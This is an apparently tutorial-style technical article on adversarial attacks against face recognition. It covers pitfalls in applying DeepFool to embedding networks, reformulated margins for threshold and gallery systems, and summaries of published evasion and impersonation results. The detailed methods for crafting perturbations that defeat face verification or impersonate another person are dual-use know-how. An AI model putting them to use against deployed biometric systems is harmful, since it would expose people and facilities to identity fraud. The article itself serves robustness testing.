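A random start isn't enough for DeepFool itself if the score is the squared distance. Suppose f(x) = x for a single input value, the acceptance threshold is 1 and the attack starts at δ = 0.01. The squared distance is 0.0001 and its slope is 0.02, so DeepFool estimates that the boundary is 0.9999/0.02 ≈ 50 away, when it is actually 0.99 away. The attack jumps far past the boundary, records a success and reports a perturbation about fifty times too large. With the plain distance, the slope is 1 and the first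 step lands exactly on the boundary.

It is better to use a different photograph of the same person as the reference. The bracket in the formula is then non-zero from the start, and the test resembles real use, where the probe and the stored photograph differ. An attack that starts at distance zero has to cover the whole acceptance threshold. In the ArcFace example, the threshold is 0.6 and a typical genuine probe is already 0.29 from its reference, so using the probe as its own reference makes the system look about twice as hard to evade as it is.

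If no second photograph exists, the tester can make a substitute. Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, describe an earlier method, the self metric attack, which uses a noisy copy of the image as the reference and pushes the two embeddings apart. They work on recognising the same pedestrian across several cameras, and they value the method because an attacker often has only one picture. The noise also makes the two embeddings differ, which is necessary for a usable gradient. In their own variant, they instead turn a random rectangle of the copy grey, choosing a new rectangle at every step. The attack can then start from the clean image.

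### A wrong starting answer

The 2015 DeepFool algorithm starts from the model's original prediction, not the true label, so it always takes at least one step, even if that prediction was wrong. Some implementations add a check. ARES compares the prediction with the label the tester supplies and, if they differ, returns the clean image with zero perturbation, because the library considers an attack unnecessary.

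This check skips only misclassified images on an ordinary classifier, but it can skip nearly all images on an embedding network. Suppose a tester passes the raw embedding to ARES, along with labels that number the people in the dataset. The library compares "person 17" with the index of the largest coordinate, and the two match only by chance. With 512 coordinates and 1,000 images, about two images would reach the attack. The other 998 would be left unchanged because the test mistakenly treats the coordinates as class scores.

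The same thing happens when a tester writes a loop that runs only while the system accepts the pair. If the system rejects the genuine pair before the attack, the loop never runs. The rejection may come from an ordinary recognition error, a threshold in the wrong unit, or a face crop that differs from the one used in training.

These images also distort the statistics. Suppose the system rejects 100 of 1,000 genuine pairs before any attack. A script that counts rejections after the attack reports a success rate of at least 10%, and the 100 perturbations of size zero lower the average perturbation size. A script that counts altered images records those 100 pairs as failed attacks. The remedy is to run the system on the clean images first, attack only those it handles correctly, and report how many were left out.

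### An untouched image or an unchanged answer

When DeepFool fails, it has either returned the original image or changed the image without changing the system's answer. An unchanged image is no evidence of robustness, because the system never faced an attack. If the image did change, the system tolerated that particular change, but this is weak evidence of robustness if the attack targeted embedding coordinates or training classes instead of the match.

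The tester should subtract the original image from the returned one, because the perturbation the attack returns may differ from the one the model received. CleverHans and ARES, for example, clip images to values between 0 and 1 by default. If a face model expects values between −1 and 1, clipping sets every negative value to zero. This damages a large part of the image and may change the system's decision even without DeepFool's perturbation. The tester should then compute the embeddings of both images, measure their distances to the reference and apply the system's real decision rule to each.

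Sometimes the attack changes the image and reports a failure itself. It may have reached its step limit, or it may have stopped just short of the boundary. The latter is more likely with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose default overshoot is 20,000 times smaller than the original. Both are problems with the search, and the tester can deal with them by changing the settings. The five set-up mistakes need a different fix:

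| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every attack succeeds with a tiny change, but the distance to the reference hardly moves | Embedding coordinates serve as class scores | Rotate all embeddings: the system's decisions stay the same, but DeepFool's label changes |
| The label changes from one person outside the gallery to another, and the match holds | The attack uses classes left over from training | Remove the class layer: the system's decisions stay the same |
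| An error message, a NaN image or a suspicious "class 0" | The label comes from a lookup or a hard threshold | Add slight noise: the distance changes, but the outputs don't |
| The image is unchanged or full of NaN values, and the starting distance is exactly zero | The clean image is its own reference | Use another photograph of the person: the gradient is no longer zero |
| The clean image comes back before the first step | The starting answer is wrong, or the label numbers don't correspond | Run the system on the clean images and compare its answers with the supplied labels |

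## When a class boundary is crossed but the match survives

An attack on embedding coordinates or leftover class scores often changes the label with a tiny perturbation, which DeepFool counts as success. The system can still accept the probe, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary it crossed, and that boundary is not the edge of the acceptance region. How often this happens depends on the threshold, how far inside the region the probe started, and the direction in which the attack moved the embedding.

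### An example on the unit circle

Suppose embeddings are two-dimensional unit vectors, so they lie on a circle. The reference is at 0°, and a genuine probe, another photograph of the same person, is at 20°. Two points θ degrees apart on the circle have a Euclidean distance of 2 sin(θ/2), so the probe is 0.347 from its reference. Assume the system accepts distances up to 1.0, which corresponds to an angle of 60°.

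The network still has a class layer from training, and the boundary between its classes A and B is at 30°, for example because their weight vectors have equal length and lie at 10° and 50°. Neither class is the enrolled person. DeepFool moves the probe just past 30°, the label changes from A to B, and the attack ends. The probe is now about 0.518 from the reference, well within the threshold.

If the tester passes in the raw embedding instead, DeepFool treats the two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, as class scores. The scores are equal at 45°, so the attack stops just past that angle, at a distance of about 0.765, where the system still accepts the probe.

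| Position of the probe | Angle | Distance to the reference | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20° | 0.347 | match | match |
| At the class boundary | 30° | 0.518 | match | match |
| At equal coordinates | 45° | 0.765 | match | no match |

With a threshold of 0.7, the acceptance region ends at 41°, so the attack on the coordinates now evades the system, but the attack on the class layer still fails. DeepFool used neither threshold, so it succeeded at 0.7 by chance.

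If the angle grows in proportion to the perturbation, the usual overshoot of 0.02 only moves the end point of the attack on the class layer from 30° to 30.2°. Reaching 60° would require a perturbation four times as large, which means an overshoot of 3. A tester who takes DeepFool's perturbation as the smallest one that breaks the match would underestimate the system's robustness by a factor of four.

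The attack can also move the probe towards the reference. If the nearest class boundary were at 12°, DeepFool would shorten the distance from 0.347 to 0.209. With more than two coordinates, the embedding can also move sideways. On an ordinary sphere, a probe that starts 20° from the reference and moves 10° at a right angle to the line between them ends up only 22.3° away. On the unit sphere in 512 dimensions, one direction leads straight away from the reference and 510 are at right angles to that direction.

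There is a simple condition under which the match is certain to survive. Let d₀ be the distance between probe and reference before the attack, T the threshold, and m the distance between the embeddings of the original and the altered image. By the triangle inequality, the new distance is at most d₀ + m, so the system still accepts the probe if

m < T − d₀

With T = 1.0, the right-hand side is 0.653. The attack on the class layer moves the embedding by 0.174 and the attack on the coordinates moves it by 0.433, so neither can break the match. With T = 0.7, the right-hand side falls to 0.353, and the attack on the coordinates exceeds it. That makes evasion possible but not certain, because the embedding may not move directly away from the one it is matched against. The condition applies to Euclidean distances, so a cosine threshold has to be converted first.

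### Face verification under DeepFool

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) found in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* that DeepFool can degrade face verification, as can universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. They show these results only as a bar chart, but Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) give numerical results for DeepFool in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*.

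The researchers extracted embeddings with VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and compared faces within two collections. They compared each of 858 frontal photographs from MEDS with every other. They also took 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people from PaSC, whose images are of lower quality, split them into two halves and compared every image in one half with every image in the other. They altered a random half of the images in each collection. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the system accepted at two thresholds. The first accepts 1% of different-person pairs. The second wrongly accepts different-person pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejects same-person pairs (the equal error rate).

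| Dataset | 1% false accepts: clean | 1% false accepts: DeepFool | Equal error rate: clean | Equal error rate: DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| PaSC | 54.3% | 28.6% | 84.8% | 79.8% |

DeepFool had no measurable effect on MEDS, but it almost halved the accept rate on PaSC at the stricter threshold. Goswami and colleagues also report that universal perturbations caused a significant drop on PaSC and a smaller one on MEDS. They suspect that image quality and resolution explain the difference, and when they shrank the MEDS images, the perturbations had more effect. The size of the margin T − d₀ may also contribute to the difference. Almost half of the genuine PaSC pairs fail at the stricter threshold before any attack, so many of the others are probably only just inside it, where a small movement is enough to push them out.

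The 2019 paper also lists accept rates of 30.5% on MEDS and 14.6% on PaSC for VGG-Face on "distorted" images. These rates appear to pool several distortions, including crude ones such as black grid lines across the face or a bar over the eyes, so quoting them as DeepFool results would be misleading.

Even the DeepFool figures need careful interpretation. With half of the images altered, about a quarter of the pairs contain no altered image, which dilutes the effect. Goswami and colleagues also seem to have reset the threshold after the attack to keep false accepts at 1%. Part of the drop on PaSC could then come from different people's embeddings moving closer together and forcing a stricter threshold, whereas a deployed system would keep its old one. They also write that they computed the network-specific distortions on ImageNet and then applied them to faces. This makes sense for a universal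 perturbation, but DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for each image, so it is unclear whether every face received its own.

The clean accept rates are also inconsistent. Another table in the same paper gives lower rates for VGG-Face, 31.2% on PaSC and 60.1% on MEDS. Against those baselines, DeepFool would have changed matching on PaSC by less than three points and improved it on MEDS by almost 19. An improvement that large is hard to believe, so the higher clean rates are probably the right ones for this experiment.

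### Does DeepFool ever have no effect at all?

No published experiment appears to support the stronger claim that DeepFool has no effect at all on embeddings trained with the triplet loss. Goswami and colleagues studied OpenFace, an open-source implementation of FaceNet, which would have been a natural test case. But they ran DeepFool only on VGG-Face, because it was the only one of their networks for which the attacks' developers had supplied precomputed models.

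A match is guaranteed to survive DeepFool only if the attack moves the embedding by less than T − d₀, the gap between the match threshold and the pair's original distance. The movement can easily stay below this limit when DeepFool treats the coordinates of a triplet-trained network's embedding as class scores, since with 512 coordinates a movement of about 0.009 can be enough to change which one is largest. If DeepFool moves the embedding only that far, it can break only matches that were already within 0.009 of the threshold. There will be very few of these, though perhaps some in a large test. The movement can be larger, because DeepFool minimises the change to the pixels and not the change to the embedding.

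### Images that change identity and still match

Massoli and colleagues tested attacks other than DeepFool, but their evasion experiment isolates the geometry better because it used only altered images that the attack's own test had already classified as a different person. After either untargeted attack, roughly nine in ten of these images still matched other photographs of the original person.

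This is more surprising for the attack that worked directly on embeddings. It stopped when the nearest average embedding belonged to someone else, but the point where that happens is not the edge of the acceptance region. So replacing class scores with embedding distances is not enough if the attack stops at the wrong boundary. Massoli and colleagues also explain that an untargeted attack ends as soon as the image has a different identity and moves it no further from the original.

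Their threshold, a cosine of 0.448, corresponds to an angle of 63° or a Euclidean distance of 1.05, close to the 1.0 in the circle example. They chose it at the equal error rate, where the system wrongly rejects about one in 25 genuine pairs and wrongly accepts about the same proportion of pairs of different people. A building's access control would need a stricter threshold, at which the same altered images would more often fail to match.

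An altered image can match two people at once. If a second person's reference is at 90° on the circle, the nearest reference changes at 45°, where the probe is 0.765 from both. With a threshold of 1.0, a verification check would accept it as either person. Something similar seems to have happened in the targeted attack on embeddings, where impersonation succeeded far more often than evasion (92.8% vs. 18.9%). Unless the two tests used very different images, most of the altered images must have passed as both people.

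Impersonation can fail in the reverse way, when a network labels a photograph "person B" but the photograph's embedding is still too far from B's reference to match. Massoli and colleagues measured the distance from altered images to the average embedding of their new class. The attacks on the class layer left the images further away than the attack on embeddings did.

A larger impersonation experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) tried to make each of 100 source faces match each of 100 target faces, changing no pixel value by more than 10 grey levels. One attack targeted class labels. Because the people were generally not in the training data, it had to use whichever training identity the network predicted for the target face. The other attack reduced the distance between the two faces' embeddings.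 They counted an attack as successful if this distance fell below a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

Zhong and Deng made the adversarial images on one network and tested them on another, using four networks with different training data. In all twelve source-target pairs, the iterative attack on embeddings succeeded about two to eight times as often as the iterative attack on labels. Their highest success rates were 66% and 32%, respectively. These results are weaker evidence about attacks with full access to the model, because part of the gap may come from the transfer. Zhong and Deng point out that different face networks have more similar embedding spaces than class lists.

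### Class attacks on image retrieval

Retrieval has no threshold, but class attacks run into a related problem there. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, explain why they still work to some extent. The networks in their study compute class scores from the embedding f as

p = Wf + b

The weights W and the offsets b are fixed, so an attack can change the scores only by changing f. Changing f usually makes the image less similar to its true matches, although the attack doesn't optimize for that.

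The match can survive because the attack moves f in the wrong direction. To lower the predicted class's score, the attack pushes f away from that class's weight vector. If the person in the photograph was in the training data, their other photographs are probably close to this vector, so f moves away from them too. For someone new, the predicted class is only the training identity that happens to score highest. Zheng and colleagues argue that its weight vector is then a poor guide to where the person's other photographs are.

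Some changes to f also have no effect on the class scores. The embeddings in this study have 2,048 numbers, and the network for pedestrian search has only 751 training classes, so f can change in at least 1,297 independent directions without affecting any score. Movement in these directions can still change distances between embeddings, but a class attack has no gradient along them.

Their alternative, the opposite-direction feature attack (ODFA), ignores the classes and pushes the embedding towards the point exactly opposite its starting position. It minimises

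‖ f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖ + f(x)/‖f(x)‖ ‖²

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The expression equals 2 + 2 cos θ for an angle θ between the two embeddings, so it falls from 4 to 0 as they move apart. Its slope is −2 sin θ, so ODFA also needs a slightly noisy starting image. The gradient formula in the paper hides this because it leaves out the effect of scaling f(x′) to length one.

Zheng and colleagues compared ODFA with three class attacks. The fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods lower the score of the predicted class, while the least-likely class method raises the score of the lowest-scoring class. The test sets were Market-1501, photographs of pedestrians, and CUB-200-2011, photographs of birds. No person or species appeared in both training and testing. Without an attack, the nearest image was a correct match for 88.6% of the pedestrian queries and 44.5% of the bird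 queries. The table shows how far this share, Recall@1, fell when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2, 8 or 16 grey levels.

| Attack | Pedestrians: 2 | Pedestrians: 8 | Pedestrians: 16 | Birds: 2 | Birds: 8 | Birds: 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 81.8% | 38.8% | 8.5% | 38.4% | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Basic iterative | 81.1% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 37.6% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
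| Least-likely class | 83.9% | 29.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| ODFA | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.7% | 39.3% | 8.0% | 1.8% |

With large budgets, ODFA, which targets the embedding, did clearly more damage. With 2 grey levels, the basic iterative method was slightly better, so class attacks can still work, and the choice of target matters little when the embedding can hardly move. On CIFAR-10, where the training and test classes are the same, the basic iterative method did more damage at small budgets because it is built to change the predicted class. With 4 grey levels, it reduced classification accuracy to 5.0%, while ODFA reduced it only to 27.6%.

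The researchers also attacked a stronger pedestrian model that ranked a correct match first for 92.7% of clean queries. With a perturbation of 16 grey levels, the basic iterative method lowered Recall@1 only to 73.0%, while ODFA lowered it to 34.0%. The fast gradient sign method, usually the weaker of the two class attacks, lowered it to 37.1%. Perhaps small, precise steps against the class layer disturb the rest of the embedding less than one large, crude step does, but the experiment doesn't test this.

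Zheng and colleagues mention DeepFool without testing it, and its effect would probably be smaller than any of these. The class attacks in the table keep changing the image until they reach their limit on steps or perturbation size, whereas DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. On ImageNet, the average change at that point is typically well under one grey level. Even with a limit of 2 grey levels, the class attacks reduced Recall@1 on pedestrians by less than eight points.

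### When the match does change

Crossing a class boundary can break a match if the probe is already close to the edge of the acceptance region. Suppose the probe starts at 55° instead of 20°, and the nearest class boundary is at 65°. DeepFool again moves the probe by 10°, but the distance now rises from 0.923 to 1.075, and the system rejects the probe. Blurred photographs, unusual poses and strict thresholds make such cases more common. A test with only clear, frontal photographs may therefore show no effect even if the same attack would break many matches in deployment.

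An attack can also break the match by going far beyond the class boundary. In the circle example, the weight vectors of classes A and B are at 10° and 50°. At 60°, the edge of the acceptance region, the cosine is 0.985 for B and 0.643 for A, a difference of 0.342. If the class layer multiplies cosines by 64, as ArcFace does, B's logit is about 22 higher than A's. The Carlini-Wagner attack would stop at 30° with κ = 0, but with κ = 22 it would move the probe to the edge. The κ needed depends on where the weight vectors are, and a tester who can calculate it already knows enough to attack the distance directly.

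The result carries over most reliably when the class boundaries are also the boundaries of the decision rule. This is the case for an identification system that always returns the nearest reference, with no threshold, if the class layer uses the references as its weight vectors and has no offsets. For embeddings of length one, the nearest reference is the one with the highest dot product with the probe, so the layer and the lookup give the same answer for every image, and any change of label is a change of identity. A layer trained on the people in the gallery comes close to this only if each person's weight vector points in nearly the same direction as that person's reference.

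Crossing a class boundary doesn't determine the verification result, because verification compares the probe with only one reference. If two people's references are at 0° and 90°, identification switches from the first person to the second at 45°, but verification with a distance threshold of 1.0 accepts the probe as the first person up to 60°. The same altered photograph can therefore be misidentified in a gallery search and still unlock its owner's phone.

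## Restating DeepFool for a threshold or a gallery

A distance-based decision rule also has boundaries, so DeepFool can attack an embedding model if it is given scores that describe those boundaries. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### One reference and a threshold

For verification, let a be the reference and T the acceptance threshold. The margin is

m(x) = T − ‖f(x) − a‖

The margin is positive when the system accepts the probe, zero at the edge of the acceptance region, and negative outside it. It can therefore replace the single score in the two-class version of DeepFool.

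Let u be the unit vector that points from the reference to the probe's embedding, (f(x) − a)/‖f(x) − a‖. Panum and colleagues give the gradient of the distance, which is Jᵀu in the notation used earlier, with J as the matrix of derivatives of the embedding. The gradient of the margin is −Jᵀu, so the DeepFool step becomes

r = m(x) Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖²

The length of each step is m(x)/‖Jᵀu‖, the distance the embedding still has to move divided by the rate at which that distance changes with the image. Each step needs only one gradient. As before, the reference has to come from a different photograph.

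In the unit-circle example, the reference is at 0°, the probe is at 20° and the threshold is 1.0. If the input is the angle θ in radians, the distance is 2 sin(θ/2), which grows at the rate cos(θ/2).

| | Angle | Distance | Margin | Rate | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0° | 0.347 | 0.653 | 0.985 | 0.663 rad = 38.0° |
| After one step | 58.0° | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.875 | 0.035 rad = 2.0° |
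| After two steps | 59.99° | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.866 | 0.0002 rad = 0.01° |

The steps stay just short of 60° because the distance grows more slowly as the angle widens. The usual overshoot of 0.02 increases the total change from about 40° to 40.8°, and the system rejects the probe. The misdirected attacks gave 10° for the class layer and 25° for the raw coordinates, but those were distances to boundaries this system does not use.

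### A gallery as a linear classifier

For identification, each enrolled identity j gets the score

s_j(x) = −‖f(x) − a_j‖²

The highest score belongs to the nearest reference. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which introduced a method for recognising new classes from a few examples, expands the same expression:

−‖f(x) − a_j‖² = −‖f(x)‖² + 2a_j·f(x) − ‖a_j‖²

The first term is the same for every identity, so it does not affect which score is highest. The other two form a linear function of the embedding, with weights 2a_j and offset −‖a_j‖². If all references have the same length, the offsets are also equal, and only 2a_j·f(x) matters. The gallery is then a linear classifier on top of the network, with the references as its weight vectors. It needs no training, and enrolling a person adds a vector.

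DeepFool can now compare the current identity o with any other identity k. The difference in scores and the difference in gradients are

g_k = 2(a_k − a_o)·f(x)

w_k = 2Jᵀ(a_k − a_o)

Suppose a second person's reference is at 90° on the circle. The two scores are equal at 45°, and the first DeepFool step moves the probe from 20° to 46.7°, where the second person is nearer. The attack on raw coordinates also stopped at 45° because the real references in this example lie on the axes. The formula shows that using coordinates as scores is equivalent to enrolling one imaginary person along each axis. In a 512-dimensional embedding, the real references would almost certainly not lie on the axes.

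Panum and colleagues define untargeted and targeted versions of the smallest-perturbation problem for the same rule. They leave the choice of algorithm open and use no threshold, so every probe gets some identity.

### "Unknown" as one more class

Most open-set biometric systems reject a probe if its best match score falls below a threshold, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025). DeepFool can handle this rule if we add a class, "unknown", whose score is always −T². An identity's score exceeds −T² exactly when its reference is closer than T. The system's answer is therefore the class with the highest score, which is the nearest person if that person is closer than T and "unknown" otherwise.

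With the "unknown" class included, the term −‖f(x)‖² no longer cancels, because the score of "unknown" does not contain it. For unit-length embeddings this term is always −1, so the system accepts the best match if the cosine a_j·f(x) is above 1 − T²/2. A distance threshold of 1.0 gives a cosine threshold of 0.5. Embeddings that are not unit length need the full expression. For example, *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) used VGG-Face embeddings with a Euclidean threshold of 630.46, whereas unit-length embeddings can be at most 2 apart.

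Squared scores put the boundary with "unknown" in the right place, but they distort DeepFool's estimate of how far away it is. If d is the current distance to the reference, the estimate from squared distances equals the one from plain distances multiplied by

(T + d) / 2d

For the probe at 20°, this factor is 1.94. The first step is then 73.7° instead of 38.0°, and the probe lands at 93.7°. The system rejects it, so DeepFool stops and reports almost twice the necessary change. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because on the unit sphere it is a linear function of the squared distance.

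The distortion can also make DeepFool choose the wrong boundary. With a threshold of 0.7 and the second person at 90°, the probe becomes "unknown" after 21.0°. Using squared scores, DeepFool estimates that this boundary is 30.9° away and that the boundary with the second person is 26.7° away, so it moves toward the second person. It ends at 46.7°, which the system still classifies as "unknown". With the plain margin, DeepFool estimates 20.5° for the "unknown" boundary and correctly chooses it. A tester should therefore use the plain margin for "unknown" and squared distances only for comparing two enrolled identities.

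### Entering a chosen region

The untargeted attack counts any changed answer as success. For an enrolled person, *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) distinguishes partial evasion, where the system mistakes the person for someone else, from full evasion, where it recognises nobody. DeepFool with an "unknown" class will cross whichever boundary seems nearer, so the tester has to record which kind of evasion occurred.

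To impersonate someone, an attacker must move the embedding into that person's region. With a threshold of 0.7, the first person's region on the circle ends at 41° and the second person's begins at 49°, so a probe between them matches nobody. Untargeted DeepFool stops just past 41°, after a change of 21°, while impersonating the second person takes a change of 29°. Continuing in the same direction works on a circle, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the shortest way out of one region usually doesn't lead to the chosen target.

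The impersonation attack needs its own margin. If b is the target's reference, the distance still to cover is

‖f(x) − b‖ − T

DeepFool steps against the gradient of this distance until the value is negative. In the example, the first step takes the probe from 20° to 51.3°, about two degrees further than necessary, because of the same curvature that made the evasion steps slightly too short. The tester can shrink this change by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a change that works and a smaller one that doesn't.

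At a threshold of 1.0, the two regions overlap, so an altered photograph can impersonate the second person and still match the first. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that some unaltered photographs also match more than one identity.

Rozsa and colleagues showed early on that attacks can reliably move an image into a chosen region. Their method, LOTS, follows the gradient of the squared distance to a target's template, in this case the average embedding of up to 50 photographs. Each step changes each pixel value by at most one grey level, and the attack stops once the distance is below the threshold. They started from photographs of 12 people and targeted all the other identities in a collection of 2,622, with thresholds that accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Every attempt succeeded within 500 steps, for both Euclidean and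 cosine distance. LOTS stops at the right boundary but doesn't minimize the perturbation needed to reach it, so its perturbations may be larger than necessary.

The LOTS paper also states that attacks on end-to-end classifiers cannot work on biometric systems whose identities differ from those in training. This is true of attacks on the training classes, but too strong as a claim about the algorithms, which can use gallery scores instead. The paper's experiment did not include a triplet-trained embedding because VGG-Face's triplet projection, an extra step after the network, was not publicly available. Rozsa and colleagues expected their attack to work on such an embedding too, though perhaps with more visible changes.

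### Published searches for the smallest change

Xue, Yang and Jing attacked face recognition with a method based on DeepFool in 2019. Kadhim and Al-Darraji (2022) describe the attack in two sentences and say that it used FaceNet to generate the altered images. They do not say which scores DeepFool compared or how often the attack succeeded, so their description is not evidence that DeepFool works on distances.

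Other algorithms provide better evidence. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that searches for the smallest change using only the system's final answers, without gradients or distances. It starts from an image that already produces the desired answer, which is random noise for evasion or a photograph of the target for impersonation. Each query tests a random change plus a small step towards the original photograph. The attack keeps the new image if it is closer to the original and still produces the desired answer. To reduce the number of queries, it favours pixels where earlier changes worked and searches over a coarse 45 × 45 pattern, which it enlarges to the full 112 × 112 image.

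The researchers attacked SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace on LFW. They used 500 pairs of photographs for each verification goal and a gallery of 500 people for identification. The table gives ArcFace's average distortion in units of 0.00001, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
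| Verification, evasion | 280 | 15 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Verification, impersonation | 230 | 12 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Identification, evasion | 320 | 16 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Identification, impersonation | 370 | 25 | 8.8 | 2.6 |

For verification evasion, these figures correspond to a typical change of about 13 grey levels per value after 1,000 queries and about one after 100,000. With 5,000 queries, the distortions were about 30 times smaller than the next best method's.

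Impersonation took less distortion than evasion in verification but more in identification. The decision rules probably explain this. In verification, an impersonating face only has to come within the threshold of the target and may still match its own reference. The identification system always returned the nearest of the 500 people, so impersonation required the altered face to be closer to the target than to anyone else, while any of the 499 wrong answers counted as evasion.

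In their supplement, Dong and colleagues compared this search with PGD, a gradient attack, on CosFace verification, using bisection to find the smallest perturbation budget at which PGD worked. PGD's distortions were larger, 1.7 against 1.1 for evasion and 0.80 against 0.53 for impersonation in the table's units. Access to gradients therefore does not guarantee a smaller perturbation, and a search that uses only decisions can show that a gradient attack was poorly chosen.

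A better gradient attack followed a year later. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*, point out that the Carlini-Wagner method needs logits, which a verification system doesn't have. For evasion, they replace its objective with

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − D(x′), 0)

Here D is the squared distance between the altered image and the reference, δ is the threshold on D, and bisection finds the constant c. The second term reaches zero at the edge of the acceptance region, so moving the image past that edge does not reduce the term further. This applies the same fix as the margin for DeepFool to a stronger attack.

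Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on LFW, each with the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy. The table shows six of them, with the thresholds converted to plain Euclidean distance. The perturbation sizes are median L2 norms divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value in grey levels.

| Model | Threshold | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
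| FaceNet | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| CosFace | 1.23 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ArcFace | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.27 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| CosFace with a larger network | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The median change was below one grey level for all 15 models. Dong and colleagues' search on ArcFace gave about 1.0 for evasion and 0.9 for impersonation, but those figures come from averages and the thresholds may differ. Yang and colleagues list FaceNet as triplet-trained, but its architecture and accuracy fit Sandberg's softmax-trained release, so its result is weak evidence about the triplet loss.

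In these white-box results, impersonation took a smaller change than evasion for 14 of the 15 models. Only the FaceNet result supports the paper's conclusion that impersonation is harder. The thresholds are a likely reason. ArcFace's threshold is equivalent to a cosine distance of 0.72. If the averages Leroy and colleagues measured for another ArcFace model apply, a genuine probe starts at a distance of 0.29 and has to move by 0.43 to evade, while a stranger starts at 1.00 and has to move by only 0.28 to impersonate.

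### Curved boundaries

In the embedding space, the boundary between two identities is flat and the edge of an acceptance region is part of a sphere. The network maps images to embeddings nonlinearly, so neither has a simple shape in pixel space. In discussing exact methods, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) likewise notes that linear constraints on an embedding do not become linear constraints on the image.

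The restated DeepFool can therefore overestimate the smallest perturbation, as the original does. Stronger minimal-perturbation attacks such as DDN and ALMA can use the same margin in place of the difference between class scores. Scionis and colleagues describe another way to improve an untargeted search: aim at a particular class but accept any wrong answer along the way. In a gallery, a tester can aim at several nearby identities and at "unknown" in separate runs, then keep the smallest perturbation.

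### Several references per person

Some systems average a person's reference photographs into one template, which leaves the formulas unchanged. Others accept a probe that is close enough to any of the references. The acceptance region is then a union of several caps, and a probe must fall outside all of them to evade a match.

Suppose one person has references at 0° and 50° on the circle, and the threshold is 1.0. The system accepts every angle from −60° to 110°. A probe at 20° is closer to the first reference, so DeepFool pushes it away from 0° and towards the second. The probe leaves the region at 110°, after a change of 90°, although the edge at −60° was only 80° away.

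A third type of system classifies an image by a vote among its k nearest references. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that an exact search for the smallest perturbation is feasible for k = 1 if the system compares pixels directly, but that the number of regions to check grows exponentially with k. Their gradient-based attack selects nearby examples of the right and wrong classes, moves the image away from the former and towards the latter, and regularly updates the selection as the image changes.

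Sitawarin and Wagner tested their attack on the handwritten digits 3 and 5, without a neural network. For k = 1, it found perturbations with an average L2 norm of 2.75 in five minutes, while the exact method took 30 hours to reach 2.48. For k = 5, the attack reached 3.09 in five minutes, while an approximate version of the older method took 44 hours and gave a larger norm, 3.25. When a neural network computes the features, the attack can get stuck, and adding random noise at the start doesn't fully solve this, so they also start it from nearby examples of other classes.

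### Large galleries

With 100,000 enrolled people, the standard algorithm would compute a gradient for each of them at every step. Restricting it to the ten nearest references takes much less computation but can miss the nearest boundary, which may belong to someone outside those ten.

The linear form offers an exact alternative. All the gradient differences contain the same matrix J, so the tester can compute J once per step, with one gradient for each of the 512 embedding coordinates. For any candidate k, let v = a_k − a_o. The squared length of the gradient difference is then

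‖w_k‖² = 4 vᵀ(JJᵀ)v

JJᵀ is 512 × 512 however large the image or the gallery, so each step requires 512 gradients and some fast matrix arithmetic instead of 100,000 gradients.

### Thresholds that change

A white-box tester normally knows the threshold, but the operator may change it later or use different values at different sites. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) lists ArcFace thresholds of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62 for false accept rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If these are cosine distances, as their size suggests, they correspond to angles of 76°, 72° and 68°. On the circle, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest shortens the evasion path of a probe at 20° from 56° to 48° and lengthens the impersonation path of a stranger at 90° from 14° to 22°. A perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret without its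 threshold, and if the final threshold is uncertain, the tester should run the attack at several plausible values.

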